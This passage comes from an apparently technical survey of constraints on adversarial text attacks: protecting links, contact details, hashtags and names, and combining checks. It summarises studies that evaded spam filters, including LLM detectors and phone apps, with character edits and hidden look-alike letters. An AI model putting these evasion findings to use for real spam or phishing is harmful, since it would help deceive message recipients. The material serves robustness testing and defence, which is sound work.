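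The comparison is somewhat unfair to LanguageTool, partly because "fluent" here also meant natural and easy to read, not just grammatical. Gemini supplied more than half of the labelled examples in the full collection, so its score is probably too high, and ModernBERT was trained on examples from the same collection. Chiang and Lee advise testing such checkers on the abnormal sentences that attacks produce, but this experiment included none.

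The experiment also suggests a use for grammar checks on language-model edits. Ziegenbein and colleagues observe that language models often make several scattered changes that depend on one another, so a reader can't accept one and reject the rest. Suppose a model changes "The train was late" to "The trains were late". If an attack then restores "was" to keep the text closer to the original, it produces "The trains was late". LBA restores original words this way after its synonym swaps. An attack that did the same to a model's rewrite would need to recheck the grammar after each restoration.

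The program should then compare the result with the model's rewrite as well as with the original post. If the post contained three errors and the rewrite contains none, checking against the original post alone would allow the attack to add three errors.

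## Links, hashtags, mentions and contact details that must stay intact

Functional equivalence requires an edited text to do what the original did, which correct spelling, correct grammar and the same meaning don't guarantee. If an attack changes "northline.example/b42" in the passenger's complaint to "northline.example/b43", the post reads the same, but anyone who follows the link sees the wrong page. In a short message, functional equivalence depends mostly on the links, hashtags, mentions and contact details that a phone or platform acts on.

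| String | What it does | One-character edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Opens a page | "northline.example/b42" → "northline.example/b43" | Another page, or an error |
| Mention | Links to an account and usually notifies it | "@NorthlineRail" → "@NorthlineRain" | Another account, or none |
| Hashtag | Files the post under a topic | "#NorthlineWatch" → "#NorthlineMatch" | The post leaves the feed that passengers follow |
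| Phone number | Reaches one line | "0118 496 0142" → "0118 496 0143" | Somebody else's phone rings |
| Email address | Reaches one mailbox | "help@northline.example" → "help@northlime.example" | The message goes astray |
| Stock ticker | Identifies one company's shares | "BHP" → "BHC" | A drug maker instead of a mining company |

Let $r(s)$ be the page, account, feed, phone line, mailbox or company that a string $s$ leads to. An edit that turns $s$ into $s'$ preserves the string's function if $r(s') = r(s)$. Testing this directly would mean opening links and calling phone numbers, so a program normally requires $s' = s$ instead.

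That is stricter than necessary. "+44 118 496 0142" reaches the same phone as "0118 496 0142", and capital letters make no difference in a domain name. A program can avoid some of these false rejections by converting strings to a standard form before comparing them. It should convert only the domain of a link to lower case, though, because "/b42" and "/B42" can be different pages. A real spammer may not even need to keep the same web address. Someone who owns two can swap one for the other, as long as the link still leads to a page they control.

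Checks on wording and meaning barely penalise a broken link. The complaint has 104 characters, so changing one character in its link gives a character score of 1 − 1/104, or 0.990. Harmlessly replacing "late" with "delayed" takes four character edits and scores lower, at 0.963. In the toy model of averaged word vectors, replacing the whole link with an unrelated word would pass TextFooler's cut-off, and a link with one wrong digit would probably score higher. Spelling checkers usually skip numbers and web addresses.

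### Finding the spans and editing around them

Unlike people's names, most links, hashtags, mentions and contact details have a recognisable form, so a program can find them by pattern matching. The full procedure has five steps.

1. Search the original text for each pattern and record where every match starts and ends.
2. Mark the matches as uneditable, or replace each one with a numbered placeholder.
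3. Edit the rest of the text.
4. Put the original strings back where the placeholders are.
5. Search the edited text with the same patterns and compare the two lists of spans.

A pattern as short as `@\w+` can match a mention. It looks for an @ followed by one or more letters, digits or underscores, though simple patterns like this lead to predictable errors.

| Type | Simple pattern | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
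| URL | "http" or "https", a colon, then everything up to the next space | Misses the passenger's link, which has no "http" |
| Email address | Everything between two spaces that contains an @ | Includes a full stop that ends the sentence |
| Mention | @, then letters, digits or underscores | Finds "@northline" inside "help@northline.example" |
| Hashtag | #, then letters, digits or underscores | Finds "#1" in "the #1 excuse" |
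| Phone number | At least ten digits, with or without spaces | Finds a long order number |

If the program searches for email addresses first and ignores the text they cover in later searches, it won't mistake part of an address for a mention. Accidentally protecting an order number does little harm, since changing it would probably be wrong anyway. Missing a link is worse, because the attack can then alter it.

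Marking spans as uneditable works well for attacks that swap one word at a time. TextAttack's pre-transformation constraints can do this with a list of phrases. The program must protect positions in the text, not just whole words, because some tokenizers split "northline.example/b42" into several pieces and an attack could edit one of them.

Placeholders suit a language model that rewrites the whole message. The model would receive "MENTION1 the 07:42 to Reading was late again, see the board: LINK1 HASHTAG1". It may drop a placeholder, repeat it or change its number, so the comparison in step 5 is essential. The program also has to restore the original strings before it queries the classifier. Otherwise the label may flip because of "LINK1", which no real passenger would write. Placeholders also hide the text of each hashtag, so the model may write something that clashes with it.

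The space around a span needs protection too. If an attack deletes the space before the hashtag, the complaint ends in "northline.example/b42#NorthlineWatch". A search for either original string would still find it, but a browser treats everything after the # as a place within the page, so the hashtag no longer files the post under a topic. Extracting the spans again reveals the problem, because the program now finds one long link instead of a link and a hashtag.

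### Three rules for comparing the spans

Let $S(x)$ be the list of protected spans in a text $x$, in order, and $n_x(s)$ the number of times the span $s$ appears in that list. A program can apply any of these rules, from the loosest to the strictest:

- **Survival:** every original span still appears, so $n_{x'}(s) \ge 1$ whenever $n_x(s) \ge 1$.
- **Equal counts:** $n_{x'}(s) = n_x(s)$ for every span $s$ in either text.
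- **Same order:** $S(x') = S(x)$.

The invented edits below show how the rules differ. In the second row, the attack keeps the passenger's link and adds a second link that leads to another site.

| Edit | Survival | Equal counts | Same order | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "@A owes @B" → "@A is in debt to @B" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| One link → the same link and a new one | Pass | Fail | Fail | No |
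| "@A owes @B" → "@B owes @A" | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| "@A owes @B" → "@B is owed money by @A" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| "@A owes @B" → "@A is owed money by @B" | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |
| "@A, pay @B. Thanks, @A" → "@A, pay @B. Thanks" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes |

The survival rule misses an added link because it checks only that the original links are still there. An extra link gives readers somewhere new to go, which changes what the post does. Requiring the original and edited posts to have the same number of links is enough to catch this.

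Changing "@A owes @B" to "@B owes @A" reverses the meaning, though both mentions still link to the right accounts. The rule that mentions must keep their order catches this edit, but it is a crude check on meaning. It rejects the harmless passive "@B is owed money by @A" and accepts "@A is owed money by @B", which swaps debtor and creditor. A similarity score can't reliably catch such swaps, because encoders often fail to distinguish sentences with reversed roles.

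The order rule is the natural choice for attacks that replace words in place. These attacks never move a protected span, so the rule won't wrongly reject a text because a span has moved. Attacks that rewrite whole sentences need more freedom. For these, requiring equal counts and separately testing who did what to whom would allow the passive and block both reversals, if the second test is reliable.

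### Spam messages with fixed contact details

Two studies of text-message spam, which share three authors and much of their method, state a rule for links and contact details. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) tested language models that were current in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested spam-filter apps for phones, published models from Hugging Face, and classifiers that the researchers trained.

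Both studies used a collection of about 67,000 messages, 39% of them spam. They set aside 10,000 messages for testing, half of them spam, and report drawing 300 spam messages from these to attack. Visible edits had to follow three rules:

- Only the 500 most frequent keywords in spam could change.
- Each keyword could change by at most one character.
- URLs, email addresses and phone numbers had to stay as they were.

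The first rule already protects most contact details, since few phone numbers are among the 500 most common keywords. But a list built from spam may well contain fragments of links, such as "http" and "com", and an attack that treats them as ordinary words would need the third rule to keep them unchanged.

The other two rules are less clear. One of the six visible attacks replaces whole words with their neighbours in a vector space, which a one-character limit should forbid. The 2026 paper's formula for that limit instead counts changed words and allows only one per message. The formula for the keyword rule requires the replacement word to be on the list, which would exclude nearly every misspelling. The paper's prose probably describes the attacks more accurately than its formulas.

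The table shows the share of spam messages that each detector caught. "Hidden edits" are changes that a reader can't see, such as replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. Each attack column gives the lowest share for any attack of that type. The hidden edits include only the two kinds that later survived a delivery test.

| Detector | Study | Unedited (%) | Visible edits (%) | Hidden edits (%) |
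|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2025 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2025 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 94.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2025 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 81.6 |
| Mezo (Android app) | 2026 | 89.6 | 47.3 | 41.2 |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 2026 | 78.5 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| VeroSMS (iPhone app) | 2026 | 79.3 | 54.8 | 40.4 |
| BERT trained on the spam collection | 2026 | 99.0 | 94.1 | 41.3 |
| The same BERT, also trained on attacked messages | 2026 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |

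The apps missed about half the spam after the most effective visible edit, which only put a space inside a keyword. All the links and phone numbers should still have worked, so the edited messages would have been as useful to a spammer as the originals. This is more worrying than a similar drop in detection from an attack that could damage the contact details. The researchers recorded each app's results by hand, so a search with hundreds of queries per message would have been impractical. An attacker who adapted to one app might do better.

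The language models were much steadier. Visible edits never lowered detection by any of the six models tested without extra training, and often raised it, perhaps because a misspelt keyword is itself a sign of spam. However, the attacked messages were all spam, so a model that labelled everything spam would score 100%. Llama 2 70B tended to over-flag, wrongly marking 53% of legitimate messages as spam in the main test. GPT-4 did so for only 0.2%, which makes its steadiness more convincing.

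There is also some doubt about which messages the researchers attacked. GPT-4 caught 85.7% of the spam in the full test set but 98.7% of the unedited messages chosen for attack, a gap far too large to be chance if those 300 messages were a random sample. Some results in the 2026 paper, such as 96.94% and 84.95%, can't be shares of 300 messages, but they match 380 and 333 out of 392. The fall in the apps' detection rates is too large for these sampling problems to explain, but small differences between detectors deserve little weight.

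The rule on links applied to every visible attack, so these results don't show how much it limited the attacks. Spam filters may also check the link itself. Salman and colleagues note that some apps look up links in reputation lists, and changing the words around a protected link doesn't take it off such a list.

### Whether the altered message arrives

A hidden edit is useless to a spammer if the phone network removes it or the recipient's phone displays it as empty boxes. The 2026 study therefore tested three kinds of hidden edit on real phones. For each kind, the researchers sent ten messages from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and to an iPhone, over SMS and over RCS, its internet-based successor. Two kinds arrived intact and looked normal on both phones. The third, which changes the order in which characters appear on screen, failed because the messaging app corrupted it before sending.

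Salman and colleagues report how detectors handled the third kind, but exclude it from their claims about real attacks. The 2025 study had counted it along with the others, without testing whether the messages could be delivered. DeepSeek-V2's detection rate of 86.2% under that attack may therefore be based on messages that nobody could have sent from an ordinary phone.

The delivery test used one SIM card in one country, and other networks may clean up messages differently. It also checked only how the messages looked, and a link containing a letter from another alphabet can look correct but not work. Both papers list the rule on URLs and contact details under visible edits only. For hidden edits, they require only that people can't see the change. If some hidden edits fell inside links or email addresses, the messages may have evaded the filter but been useless to the sender.

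### Tweets about shares

An earlier attack left similar strings intact without a stated rule. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attacked three models that predict from tweets and past prices whether a share will rise or fall. An attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so the attack reposted a tweet with one word changed, and the model received both versions. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016.

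Traders on Twitter often write a stock's ticker after a dollar sign. This *cashtag* links to the current discussion of that stock. Damaging it could make the attack fail, because a prediction model collects tweets that are relevant to a stock, and a repost with a damaged cashtag might never reach the model.

By altering one tweet, the better of two search methods changed 16.8% of Stocknet's correct predictions, 16.4% of FinGRU's and 19.7% of FinLSTM's. Random changes succeeded on 4.5%, 5.1% and 11.9%, respectively. In a trading simulation starting with $10,000, the attack on Stocknet left the investor about $3,200 worse off after roughly two years.

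The paper limits how many tweets and words may change and takes replacements from a table of similar words. It states no rule for cashtags, hashtags or links. Its ten printed examples contain 36 cashtags, six hashtags and two links, and the attack changed none of them. If the program had picked one word at random from each tweet, the chance of missing all 44 would be under 1%. One likely explanation is that the table lists no similar words for strings such as tickers. The published examples may also have been a favourable selection. Missing table entries would not protect these strings from an attack that edits single characters.

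All ten examples pass the order rule, but several change what the tweet says about the stocks. For example, "Top Buy Stocks for July 29", followed by five tickers, became "Top unsettled Stocks for July 29". The change left the tickers intact but removed the recommendation to buy the stocks.

The correct answer in this task is what the share price did next, which rewording a tweet doesn't normally change. But a model that makes a less optimistic prediction when a tweet contains "unsettled" is responding sensibly to different evidence. Xie and colleagues describe their altered tweets as semantically similar to the originals, which is hard to accept for this example.

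### Hashtags as words

Few studies seem to protect hashtags and mentions explicitly. The two spam studies protect links, email addresses and phone numbers but have no rule for hashtags or mentions, which is reasonable for text messages. The stock study has no rule for any of these strings. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which attacks sentiment analysis on Twitter, names three conditions for a successful attack: people must classify the altered text as they did the original, the meaning must be similar and the language must be fluent. A post could meet all three conditions even if one of its mentions were broken.

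Hashtags also carry meaning, which is one reason not to freeze all of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a paper on a testing method called CheckList, reports that Microsoft's sentiment-analysis team used the method on its own commercial model. One of the team's tests checked whether the model could read sentiment in hashtags that capitalize each word, such as "#WorstTrainEver".

Suppose a passenger writes "Late again #WorstTrainEver". Protecting the hashtag keeps the strongest sign of a complaint in place, so an attack may fail even if the classifier handles the rest of the post badly. Changing the hashtag to "#WorstTrainOfAll" would keep the meaning and the gold label, and hardly anyone follows either hashtag, so blocking the edit would be a false rejection. Blocking a change to "#NorthlineWatch" would be justified because passengers follow that hashtag.

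Both uses match the same pattern. The rail company could list the hashtags that people follow and protect only those, while checking that edits to the others keep their meaning. It would have to protect every hashtag in a test of whether posts reach the right public feed.

### Formats that the patterns miss

People write contact details in many ways, and spammers have a reason to choose unusual ones, which is to evade filters. A phone-number pattern that expects digits will miss "0118 four nine six 0142", and most email patterns will miss "help at northline dot example", but a reader can use both. If an attack changes "six" to "seven", the program treats this as an ordinary word substitution, even though it changes the phone number.

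Even a pattern that finds 95% of spans can leave many messages unprotected. If each message has three spans and the misses are independent, the pattern finds all three in $0.95^3$, or 86%, of messages. The attack could alter a span in the other 14%, about one message in seven. The comparison in step 5 wouldn't catch these changes, because it uses the same patterns. Before relying on the patterns, a researcher should mark the spans by hand in a sample of messages from the same source and count how many the program finds.

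A string match also can't establish that the original link or mention worked before the attack. The link may already have been dead, or the user may have renamed the account. This matters little when checking whether the edit broke something, but it matters if the researcher claims that the finished message would work in the real world.

### Errors that protection hides

An attack that never changes links or mentions can't show how much a classifier depends on them. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) gives an idea of how large that dependence can be. The study rewrote bots' tweets so that their use of URLs, hashtags, mentions and capital letters matched that of human users. This lowered a text-only detector's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random bot above a random human) from 0.842 to 0.785. Since guessing gives 0.5, the detector lost about a sixth of its advantage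 over chance.

The rewriting also changed capital letters, so the protected strings may not account for the whole loss. A detector based on the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.981 because it does not use the text.

Some systems analyse links in a separate component. The phishing detector *MultiPhishGuard* (2025) uses several language-model agents and instructs one of them to judge only the URLs in an email. An attack that keeps every URL fixed doesn't test this agent, because the agent's evidence never changes, but the attack may still fool the system through the other agents.

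Classifiers that rely on links can also mark legitimate messages as spam. Salman and Basta looked through the legitimate messages that Llama 2 70B had misclassified as spam, and concluded that URLs and phone numbers contributed to the errors because they appear in both kinds of message. They did not run a controlled test of this. An attack that changes only spam messages and keeps their links fixed wouldn't reveal the problem.

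A second test can cover the tokens that the protected attack leaves unchanged. The rail company could keep the words of a complaint and replace its link with one to another page on the same site, or remove the link. The post would still be a complaint, so any change in the classifier's answer would be an error. Swapping links needs more care with phishing, where the link can determine the gold label. An email that asks a bank customer to log in may be genuine or fraudulent depending on the address it links to.

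## Protecting names

The passenger's complaint names a place, Reading. If an attack changes "Reading" to "Slough", the post is still a well-written complaint, but it is about another train. Like a link, a name refers to one particular thing, such as a person, place or organisation. Few names have true synonyms, so nearly every replacement is wrong. Names are harder to protect than mentions because a simple pattern matches mentions, but no fixed pattern matches "Reading", "Mike" and "Alamo".

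Word-swapping attacks replace names because names such as Melbourne and Sydney appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. Counter-fitting doesn't separate these two, because it pushes apart only the antonyms on its list. A part-of-speech check allows the swap, since both are proper nouns. TextAttack's overview of published attacks lists no constraint on names for TextFooler or BAE.

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) compared their genetic algorithm, GAversary, with BAE and A2T on film reviews and news items. All three attacks still replaced proper nouns, for example changing "Melbourne" to other Australian cities. GAversary was the most effective, cutting BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5% and A2T to 59.8%. It also changed the most words,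 about 21% per review.

In one news item, GAversary changed "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours" to "Senate Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours", while A2T changed the day of the vote from Wednesday to Thursday. Singh and colleagues call the first edit subtle and the second a factual change. But a bill can pass the Senate without passing Congress, so both edits change the facts. They give examples of replaced names but don't count them, so it's unclear how much of GAversary's success depends on such replacements. They suggest named-entity recognition as a remedy.

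### Finding the names

*Named-entity recognition* is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place and organisation. In TextAttack's *The importance of constraints*, a tutorial, the developers do this with NLTK, a free language toolkit, in three steps:

1. Split the sentence into words.
2. Tag each word with its part of speech.
3. Group neighbouring words into names and give each name a type.

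In a sentence about American football, NLTK correctly finds the names "Tom Brady", "Patriots", "Super Bowl" and "Philadelphia Eagles", but it mislabels the Super Bowl, a match, as an organisation.

Researchers usually score recognisers by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported names that are correct) with recall (the share of real names found). Recognisers trained for news text score about 92 to 94 out of 100 on CoNLL-2003, a standard news collection, according to *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026). Names in posts are much harder to recognise. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, tested small models, without further training, on 300 sentences from CoNLL-2003 and 300 from WNUT-17, a collection of noisy online text.

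| Recogniser | News | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy, small model | 59.5 | 26.1 |
| GLiNER-large, a specialised recogniser | 73.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model | 75.3 | 50.6 |

*(F1, maximum 100)*

WNUT-17 is difficult partly because 98% of the names in its test set don't occur in its training set, compared with 46% for CoNLL-2003. New names keep appearing in real posts too. A name counts as found only if the recogniser gets both its exact words and its type right, so the scores understate how well a program could protect names regardless of type.

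Recognisers also rely heavily on capital letters, which many posts lack. In *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019) trained a recogniser on normal news text. It scored 92.5 on the CoNLL test set and 34.5 on the same text in lower case. They tried restoring the capitals with a *truecaser*, a program that predicts which letters should be capitals, and also tried training the recogniser on both normal and lower-case text.

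| Method | News with capitals | News in lower case | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on normal text | 92.5 | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Train on normal text, restore capitals before testing | 82.9 | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| Train on normal and lower-case text | 91.7 | 89.3 | 66.1 |

*(F1, maximum 100; the tweet scores ignore the type of name)*

Restoring capitals improved results on lower-case news but worsened them on normal news, because the program first removed the existing capitals. It didn't help on tweets, which mix both styles. A better truecaser won't necessarily fix this, since *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining* (2019) found that truecasing quality did not reliably predict how well a recogniser performed. For passengers' posts, a recogniser trained on both normal and lower-case text looks safer.

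### Comparing names before and after an edit

The simplest constraint lists the names that the recogniser finds in each text and requires the lists to have the same names in the same order. This is also the strictest rule for links and mentions.

Another option is to run the recogniser once on the original text and forbid changes to the words it marks. This takes less computation, but it misses names that the attack adds. In one customer review, TextFooler changed "compatible ram", meaning computer memory, to "obedient ramallah". The original word "ram" wasn't a name, so this method would not have protected it.

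Comparing the two lists catches "ramallah" if the recogniser identifies it as a city. But a recogniser also uses context, so an edit to a neighbouring word can make it miss a name that is still there. The constraint would then reject the edit even though the name hasn't changed. A program can avoid this by protecting the names it found in the original and checking only the new words in the edited text for added names.

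### How readers judge a changed name

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) tested whether readers mind a changed name more than other bad word swaps. They used reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. They trained BERT to predict whether a man or a woman had written a review, then attacked it with TextFooler, which changed BERT's prediction for 3,426 of the 4,095 reviews it had classified correctly.

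Crowd workers compared 1,800 of the altered reviews with their originals, with the changed words in colour, and rated them from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). The researchers call this measure *adversarial closeness*. Three workers rated each of 300 reviews, and one worker rated each of the rest. For film reviews, the ratings correlated at 0.58 with the suspicion ratings from the earlier study by Tonni and colleagues.

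The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each of three kinds of edit raised the rating, with the other two held constant. The three kinds were changed names, replacements that can't serve as the original word's part of speech (such as "technician" for "technical"), and foreign words (such as "lois", French for "laws", in place of "bill").

| Kind of edit | Reviews | Mean rating | Estimated effect | p-value |
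|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed name | 100 | 3.12 | +0.32 | 0.003 |
| Inconsistent word form | 598 | 2.84 | +0.01 | 0.80 |
| Foreign word | 22 | 2.78 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| All reviews | 1,800 | 2.82 | – | – |

Only changed names had a statistically significant effect on ratings (p ≈ 0.003). The effect was modest, a third of a point on a five-point scale, and the three kinds of edit together explained only 0.5% of the variation. The result for foreign words is inconclusive because 22 reviews are too few to detect an effect of that size.

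In the published counts, all 100 reviews with changed names are among the 300 that three people rated. An even spread would have put about 17 there. The researchers may have chosen the reviews with changed names for extra ratings, or they may have looked for changed names only among those 300. If they looked only there, the other 1,500 reviews contain uncounted name changes, which would probably make the estimated effect too small. The workers who rated the 300 may also have been stricter, which would make the estimate too large.

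Individual ratings were very noisy. On average, the three ratings of a review lay 0.62 points from their median, and 0.72 points when the edit had changed a name. Three ratings drawn at random from the study's overall distribution would lie about 0.56 points from their median. There is therefore no sign that the workers agreed more than they would by chance, although ratings of those 300 reviews may have been more spread out than the rest. Despite this noise, an average over 100 reviews can still reveal a difference.

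### Three constraints on odd edits

Tonni and colleagues then added a constraint to TextFooler for each kind of edit.

- **Names.** The spaCy library looks for people, organisations, countries or cities, and other places. The program rejects any candidate that changes one.
- **Inflection.** The program first adds other forms of the original words to the list of candidates, as the Morpheus attack does. It then rejects a replacement unless its part of speech matches one of the original word's possible forms.
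- **Language.** A language detector examines each new word, and the program rejects the text if English isn't among the languages it detects for that word.

Before the attack, the researchers also ran a spelling corrector and a truecaser to help spaCy find the names.

In one of their examples, a review mentions importing cables "from the us and china". TextFooler had changed "china" to "porcelain", and the result was rated 5. With the constraints, "china" stayed and the rating was 3. The program also protected "alamo", a car-hire firm, although spaCy labelled it as a person. This mistake did no harm because the program freezes every name, but a rule that replaces people's names with other people's names would have swapped the firm's name for a person's.

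The other two constraints allow some odd edits. "Excellent service" became "marvelous servicing", which the inflection constraint accepts because "servicing" is a form of the verb "service". The constraint doesn't check whether that form fits the sentence. "Salesperson" became "marchand", French for "merchant", despite the language constraint. A single word gives a language detector little evidence.

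### Did the constraints improve the texts?

The researchers reran the attack with all three constraints on the 449 reviews rated 4 or 5, and asked workers to rate the results. The new version got a better (lower) rating in 247 cases, or 55%. For the final collection of 1,800, the researchers used the new version in those cases and the old one in the rest. They report that the average rating fell from 2.82 to 2.54.

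Attacking only the worst-rated reviews again makes their ratings likely to improve even if the constraints do nothing. Some of those reviews were rated badly because they happened to get a harsh judge, and a second judge would probably be kinder. If ratings were pure chance, about 354 of the 449 would have improved on a second rating of the same text. Ratings presumably aren't pure chance, but the researchers needed new ratings of the old versions to separate luck from real improvement.

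Keeping the better version of each review means the average can't get worse. A fair comparison would include all the new versions, even the worse ones.

The size of the improvement is also in doubt. Tonni and colleagues report that 103 reviews went from a rating of 4 to a rating of 1, but the final collection has only 20 more reviews rated 1 than the first collection. The totals fit much better if those 103 reviews went from 4 to 3, so the order of the columns may have been reversed. The final distribution also gives an average of 2.59, not 2.54. Two of the five published examples had a first rating of 3, so they shouldn't have been in the second attack.

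The researchers tested the constraints together, so even a real improvement would be weak evidence about the effect of protecting names. Only 31 of the 449 reviews had a changed name. At most 191 had any of the three kinds of edit, so at least 56 of the 247 improvements came from reviews without any. The extra word forms, the spelling corrector or a second attempt may account for these improvements. In one example, the corrector changed the reviewer's own "effecient" to "efficient", which could affect a rating by itself.

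The researchers don't report the attack's success rate with the constraints in force. Some of the 202 reviews that didn't improve may be ones where the constrained attack failed to flip the label. The tighter similarity limits in TFAdjusted made the texts better but cut the attack's success rate by more than 70 percentage points. It isn't known whether protecting names lowers the rate by nearly as much.

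### Lower case, nicknames and ordinary words

Most of these test cases for a name constraint are invented. The first comes from the Trustpilot review.

| Text | Edit | Right decision | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "from the us and china" | "china" → "porcelain" | Block | Without a capital, the recogniser misses the country |
| "my gran's china arrived broken" | "china" → "porcelain" | Accept | A truecaser wrongly adds a capital |
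| "Reading was packed again" | "Reading" → "Perusing" | Block | Any first word has a capital, so it is little help |
| "Delays again at Slough" | "Delays" → "Hold-ups" | Accept | The recogniser takes a capitalised first word for a name |
| "Liz at the gate was rude" | "Liz" → "Elizabeth" | Accept if it's the same person | The strings differ, so the constraint blocks the edit |
| "Smudge at the gate was rude" | "Smudge" → "Stain" | Block | The recogniser doesn't know the nickname |

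Whether a constraint protects a lower-cased name depends on its named-entity recogniser. In tests for *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025), NLTK's recogniser found no names in lower-cased aviation records. When the records were in capitals, it labelled every name it found as an organisation. A constraint that used this recogniser would let an attack replace the country name "china" with "porcelain" in lower-cased text.

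In a film review, TextFooler changed "crystal and de niro", the names of two actors, to "crystalline and las pesci". "Crystal" is also an ordinary word, so in lower case only the context shows that it refers to a person.

A list of names can help where a recogniser fails. The rail company knows its stations, so it could protect all their names and common short forms. It could also record which names refer to the same place, so that an abbreviation counts as equal to the full station name. The entry for Reading would also match the verb in "I was reading on the train", but blocking edits to that word would be a small loss. A recogniser or a person would still have to find passengers' own names and nicknames for staff.

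### Swapping names on purpose

Some tests instead change only names. The constraint in TextAttack's tutorial accepts an edit only if it replaces one name with another. In its example, a news item describes a pension dispute at the firms Turner Newall and Federal Mogul. Changing "Turner" to "Knapp" and "Mogul" to "Titan" changed the classifier's answer from business (75% confidence) to science and technology (61%). The edit changes the item's meaning, since it now describes different companies, but a pension dispute is still business news, so the new answer is a real error that a rule against changing names would have hidden.

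The tutorial's code is less strict than its description. It runs the recogniser but keeps only each word's part-of-speech tag, so the constraint tests whether both words are tagged as proper nouns. This allows a city's name to replace a person's. TextAttack's developers also note that their detector often mistakes headlines and first words for names.

TextAttack also has a built-in name swap, which replaces people's names with random first or last names when a recogniser has marked them with at least 70% confidence. By default, it changes each occurrence separately, so if "Sharon" appears twice, one may become "Erin" and the text is then about two people. An option replaces every occurrence with the same new name, which is better for most tests.

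*Beyond Accuracy* reports such tests of commercial sentiment services from 2019 and two language models, using tweets to airlines. A test failed if the predicted sentiment changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

| Swap | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place for another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| One person for another | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

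*(Failure rate, %)*

Changing "San Jose" to "Denver" in a tweet shouldn't change how happy the passenger sounds, so it is an error if the classifier's output changes. The program chose the new names without searching for ones that would fool the classifier, so an attacker who tried many names per tweet would probably cause more errors. The services may have improved in the years since they were tested.

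The same paper tests models that decide whether two questions ask the same thing. In this task, the correct answer depends on whether a name changes in both questions or only one. If a program replaces "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions, the answer should stay the same, and BERT failed 11.8% of these tests. If it changes a name in only one of two duplicate questions, the answer should become "different", and BERT failed 35.1% of those tests.

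Before choosing a rule for protecting names, a tester has to know what the gold label depends on. If a rail company only sorts posts into complaints, questions and praise, it can replace "Reading" with "Leeds" to look for errors. If it sends complaints to regional teams, that swap changes the right answer. Names can also carry an opinion. Replacing "Scrooge" with "Tom" in "The guard is a real Scrooge" removes most of the complaint.

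An attack meant to preserve a text's meaning should leave names unchanged. Testers can swap names to check whether a classifier treats people or places differently, but they should not then describe the edited text as having the same meaning.

The Trustpilot experiment shows that whether a name should be protected depends on the attack setting. One review ended "cheers mike", and TextFooler changed "mike" to "michaela". If Mike was the salesperson, the new version thanks the wrong person. If Mike was the reviewer, the name was strong evidence for the label "male", and readers who saw only the new version would probably answer "female". But someone who wants to hide their gender from a classifier might want exactly that edit, and a constraint that protects the signature would prevent it.

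## Combining the checks

An attack setting usually imposes several requirements at once, so a researcher has to turn several checks into one verdict. A *filter* rejects any text that fails at least one check. A *combined score* multiplies or adds graded scores, so a high score on one check can make up for a low score on another. If $C_i$ is 1 when a text passes check $i$ and 0 when it fails, and $s_i$ is a graded score between 0 and 1, the two approaches are

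$$\text{filter} = \prod_i C_i, \qquad \text{product} = \prod_i s_i.$$

A text that narrowly fails one check gets 0 from the filter, but the product may still give it 0.8.

### The complaint goes through a filter

Suppose the rail company's testers want only harmless rewordings of the passenger's post. They apply five checks to each edit:

1. The mention, link, hashtag and departure time must stay the same and in the same order.
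2. Station names must stay the same.
3. The edit must not add a misspelling.
4. LanguageTool must not report more problems than it does in the original.
5. The edited post's embedding must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.878 with the original's.

The edits and verdicts below are invented, but the mistakes are typical of these checks.

| Edit | Rejected by | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|
| "b42" → "b24" | Protected strings | Yes |
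| "07:42" → "07:24" | Protected strings | Yes |
| "Reading" → "Slough" | Names | Yes |
| "late" → "laet" | Spelling | Yes, since this test is about rewording |
| "was late" → "were late" | Grammar | Yes |
| "late" → "deceased" | Similarity | Yes |
| "was late again" → "failed to turn up on time yet again" | Similarity | No, the meaning is the same |
| "late" → "delayed" | Nothing | Yes |
| "see the board" → "see the committee" | Nothing | No, this is the wrong sense of "board" |
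| "was late" → "was not late" | Nothing | No, the meaning is reversed |

Three edits survive, and only "delayed" is a fair rewording.

When one of the five checks misses a bad edit, the others rarely catch it. For example, adding "not" breaks only the meaning requirement, so only the similarity check is likely to stop it. False rejections, meanwhile, accumulate with each added check. If each check wrongly blocks 5% of good edits and the errors are independent, the five together accept only $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of good edits.

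As long as each check compares the candidate with the original, the order of the checks affects the running time but not the verdict. Comparing strings takes almost no time, so a program should do that first and run the encoder only on the candidates that remain.

### The BODEGA score

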